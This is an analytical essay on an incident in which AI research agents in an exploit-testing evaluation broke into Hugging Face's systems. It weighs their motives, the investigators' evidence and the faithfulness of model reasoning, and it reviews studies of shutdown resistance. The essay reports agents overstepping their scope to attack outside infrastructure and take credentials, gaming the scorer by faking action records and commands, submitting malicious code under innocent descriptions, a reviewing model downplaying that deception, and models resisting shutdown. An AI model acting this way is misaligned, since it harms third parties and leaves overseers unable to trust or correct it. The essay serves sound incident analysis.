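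The agents may also have joined because other agents asked them to, or to help the group. They may have been collecting passwords and access that might be useful later. The table compares three of the explanations, based on a rough reading of the evidence in the joint report.

| Evidence | To steal solutions | To learn how the test was scored | To help the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents could already calculate the flags | Unlikely if they wanted only flags, possible if they wanted worked methods | Expected | Possible |
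| Many were confident that their own task had no solution | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| They downloaded private test material | Expected | Likely | Likely |
| Over 90% of the agents already active on the message board soon joined | Possible | Possible | Expected |

The first two rows favour the hypothesis that the agents were targeting the scorer rather than the solutions. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. An agent has little reason to try to steal a solution if it is sure that none exists.

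Hugging Face mostly saw evidence of the kind in the third row. An agent that downloads a private archive of test material might be looking for the solutions, or for clues in the records of earlier attempts about how the test is marked. Hugging Face's explanation was therefore reasonable, but the company could hardly tell the two motives apart using the evidence it had.

Some of the agents' own words fit Hugging Face's explanation at least as well as METR's. The first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers had reasoned that it might find other agents' hidden logs "for exact task", and that even failed attempts could contain new ideas. That sounds more like a search for a method than a study of the scorer. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting to share.

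### How firm is METR's answer?

The investigators tried to count the agents' motives. They took 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, label the reasons each agent had given. An agent could have several labels. The model labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or earlier attempts, 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials, 25 as following an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers.

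These figures do little to distinguish between the two main explanations, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both labels. The investigators' preference rests more on a second count, in which the model chose a primary motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to inspect these labels carefully and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. A moderate bias in the labelling could have produced the whole difference. Suppose that 45 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and 45 mainly wanted solutions, but the model put a third of the second group in the first. The counts would then be 60 and 30.

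The agents in the sample also all joined once the attack was well under way. An agent that joins hundreds of others may have a different reason from the agent that started the search for Hugging Face passwords. That search began two days earlier, when an agent noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test and asked whether anyone could access it. Those attempts might have contained solutions, clues to the scoring, or both.

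The wider record supports METR's reading better than the count does. Before the attack, most of the agents' joint work went into making a calculated flag look legitimate. They built tools to falsify the record of their actions, and some set traps that would send the others information when the scorer ran. Several wrecked their own runs in such experiments, which they would have had less reason to risk if they had not expected the scorer to check their methods. The record is good evidence of what the group was working on, and the attack grew out of that work, but it is weaker evidence of what each of the 700 agents was trying to get from Hugging Face.

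Two people who did not know METR's conclusion could have labelled the same passages separately, which would have shown how often the motives could be told apart. The investigators could also have listed what each agent opened first once it reached private data. Passing over a folder of solutions to read the scoring code would be much better evidence of motive than downloading everything.

### Who had which records

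Four organizations contributed to the published accounts, but they did not conduct four independent investigations.

| Investigator | Main records | Supplied by | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 of the attackers' actions | Logs that the agents left on a rented computer, and its own systems | Actions, with little to show the reasons for them |
| OpenAI | Agents' transcripts, security alerts, stored files | Its own systems | It was investigating itself |
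| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI | Six days on site, within a scope that OpenAI set |

The strongest corroboration concerns who carried out the attack, because each company had part of the evidence before they shared it. OpenAI says in its technical report that on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Two unrelated attackers could conceivably have obtained the same credentials, but they are unlikely to have also used the same server and storage account.

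Hugging Face's evidence also establishes that somebody entered its systems and took credentials and internal data. The company reconstructed the intrusion from logs covering 9 to 13 July, according to the extract that skybrian posted as *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. METR and Redwood relied on Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines for the technical details, so their report doesn't independently confirm those details.

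There is no comparable second source on the agents' motives, because their reasoning and messages all came from OpenAI. METR and Redwood's first two visits produced about 285 transcripts, but OpenAI later estimated that these contained only around 30% of the messages about the attack. The investigators asked for more, and on the third visit OpenAI provided almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact step at which an agent wrote them. This is good evidence that few agents were missing from the transcripts. The check would not detect anything missing from both the messages and the transcripts, though the investigators saw no sign of such an omission.

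OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the joint report. It allowed only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning to appear word for word, and the investigators paraphrased the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by wanting companies to remain willing to invite outsiders, but they stand by their findings.

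*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes. The criticism of the terms is fair. But the outside investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and they got better data by saying openly that the first sets were incomplete.

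The two reports of 26 August are not independent of each other either. OpenAI's report drew partly on METR and Redwood's work, though METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Greenblatt's article summarises the joint investigation, which he co-wrote. OpenAI (2026) says that the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate its understanding of the agents' actions, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

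### Can an AI system testify about itself?

The agents' reasoning is tempting to use as evidence because it reads like a private record of their thoughts. One agent wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so it should continue. Fortune had suggested in July that the agents may not have considered their work cheating, but in the 10 to 30 transcripts that METR and Redwood checked for this, agents often recognized that what they were doing was unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

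This kind of statement is fairly credible because it counts against the agent that made it. The reasons the agent gave for continuing are less certain, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what caused its decision.

Researchers at Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, models learned in training to exploit hints that earned them a reward for wrong answers. They did so almost every time, but in most settings tested mentioned the hints in under 2% of cases.

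These rates come from older models answering short questions, so they don't apply directly to agents that worked for days. But they show why mentioning a motive is stronger evidence for it than silence is against it. Suppose an agent mentions a motive 25% of the time when it has that motive and 2% of the time when it doesn't. A mention then has a likelihood ratio of 12.5, which means it multiplies the odds that the agent had the motive by 12.5. Silence has a ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.77, so it lowers those odds by only about 23%.

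METR and Redwood found that the agents often wrote about evading automated checks but very rarely about hiding from people. One agent's failure to mention a motive would be weak evidence that it lacked that motive, and the same omission by hundreds of agents would be much stronger evidence if their habits were unrelated. But about 95% of these agents ran on the same model, and if that model tends to leave a certain motive out, it will do so in many transcripts.

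There is more reason to trust the agents' written reasoning in this case than in the hint experiments. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it can hardly plan a break-in over several days without recording the steps. The agents also seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, yet a search of all the transcripts found no agent planning to disguise its reasoning to fool the scorer. OpenAI says it tries not to train models on the content of their reasoning, which should give the models less cause to disguise it. As with Nosenko's account of himself, the most reliable parts are those supported by other evidence, such as the messages the agents sent and the risks they took.

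The record of actions is also not fully reliable, because about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one faked command or result. The fakes the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but a better fake would have been harder to notice.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators could read only a small part of them. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the remaining reading and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, wrote that the first may have made it sound too serious. Wijk and colleagues found no instance of Sol lying, but were not confident they would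 have noticed one. A model from another company would have been a useful check, though not a fully independent one, since models share many errors.

Even a candid agent could not report every cause of its behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had done so during a period when agents could already use an improvised message board and reach the internet. That training may have rewarded the behaviour that led to the attack, but an agent would have no reason to mention this and perhaps no way of knowing it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Investigators could answer that only with the company's training records and new experiments.

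### Changing the instructions

A dispute about an earlier experiment shows how to test a stated reason. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with a shutdown when warned that their computer was about to shut down in the middle of a task. One possible explanation was a drive for self-preservation. Another was that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and had put the task first.

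Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined the second explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it was trying, misguidedly, to complete what it took to be its main goal. To check this without relying on the model's reasoning, they changed the prompt to say explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, and the model stopped resisting shutdown.

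A clearer instruction was enough to stop Gemini, which is good evidence that it was not acting on a strong drive to survive. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* thought another explanation fitted the data better than ambiguity. On this view, the model recognizes that staying switched on helps with many goals, but does not give this enough weight to disobey an explicit order. Another participant disagreed, and saw little further evidence of general self-preservation in the experiment. Changing the prompt can't settle their dispute, because a model would obey a clear order on either explanation.

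Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models wanted to survive. They too thought that a drive to complete the task explained most of the resistance, but they disagreed with their critics about whether clear instructions always work. In their original post, *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, they had tried increasingly explicit wording, ending with an order to prioritize allowing the shutdown over "literally any other instruction". This reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in OpenAI's models.

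Palisade's 2026 paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Resistance varied greatly between models, and it also depended on the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey that instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Ambiguity therefore explains much of the behaviour, but one successful rewording isn't enough to conclude that ambiguity explains all of it in every model.

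Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym's instructions allowed the agents to use only the intended flaw, and the agents discussed this restriction at length while trying to get around it. They may still have treated requests on the message board as instructions. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in some situations.

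Researchers could test the agents' motives in the same way, on a sealed imitation of Hugging Face. They could put the scoring code and the solutions in separate places, equally hard to reach, and record which the agents tried first. They could also run a version in which they told the agents, truthfully, that a calculated flag would pass. Agents whose only goal was to pass should then submit the flag and leave the site alone. If they attacked it anyway, helping the group or gaining access would become a more likely motive. METR and Redwood could not run such tests on the main model in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack.
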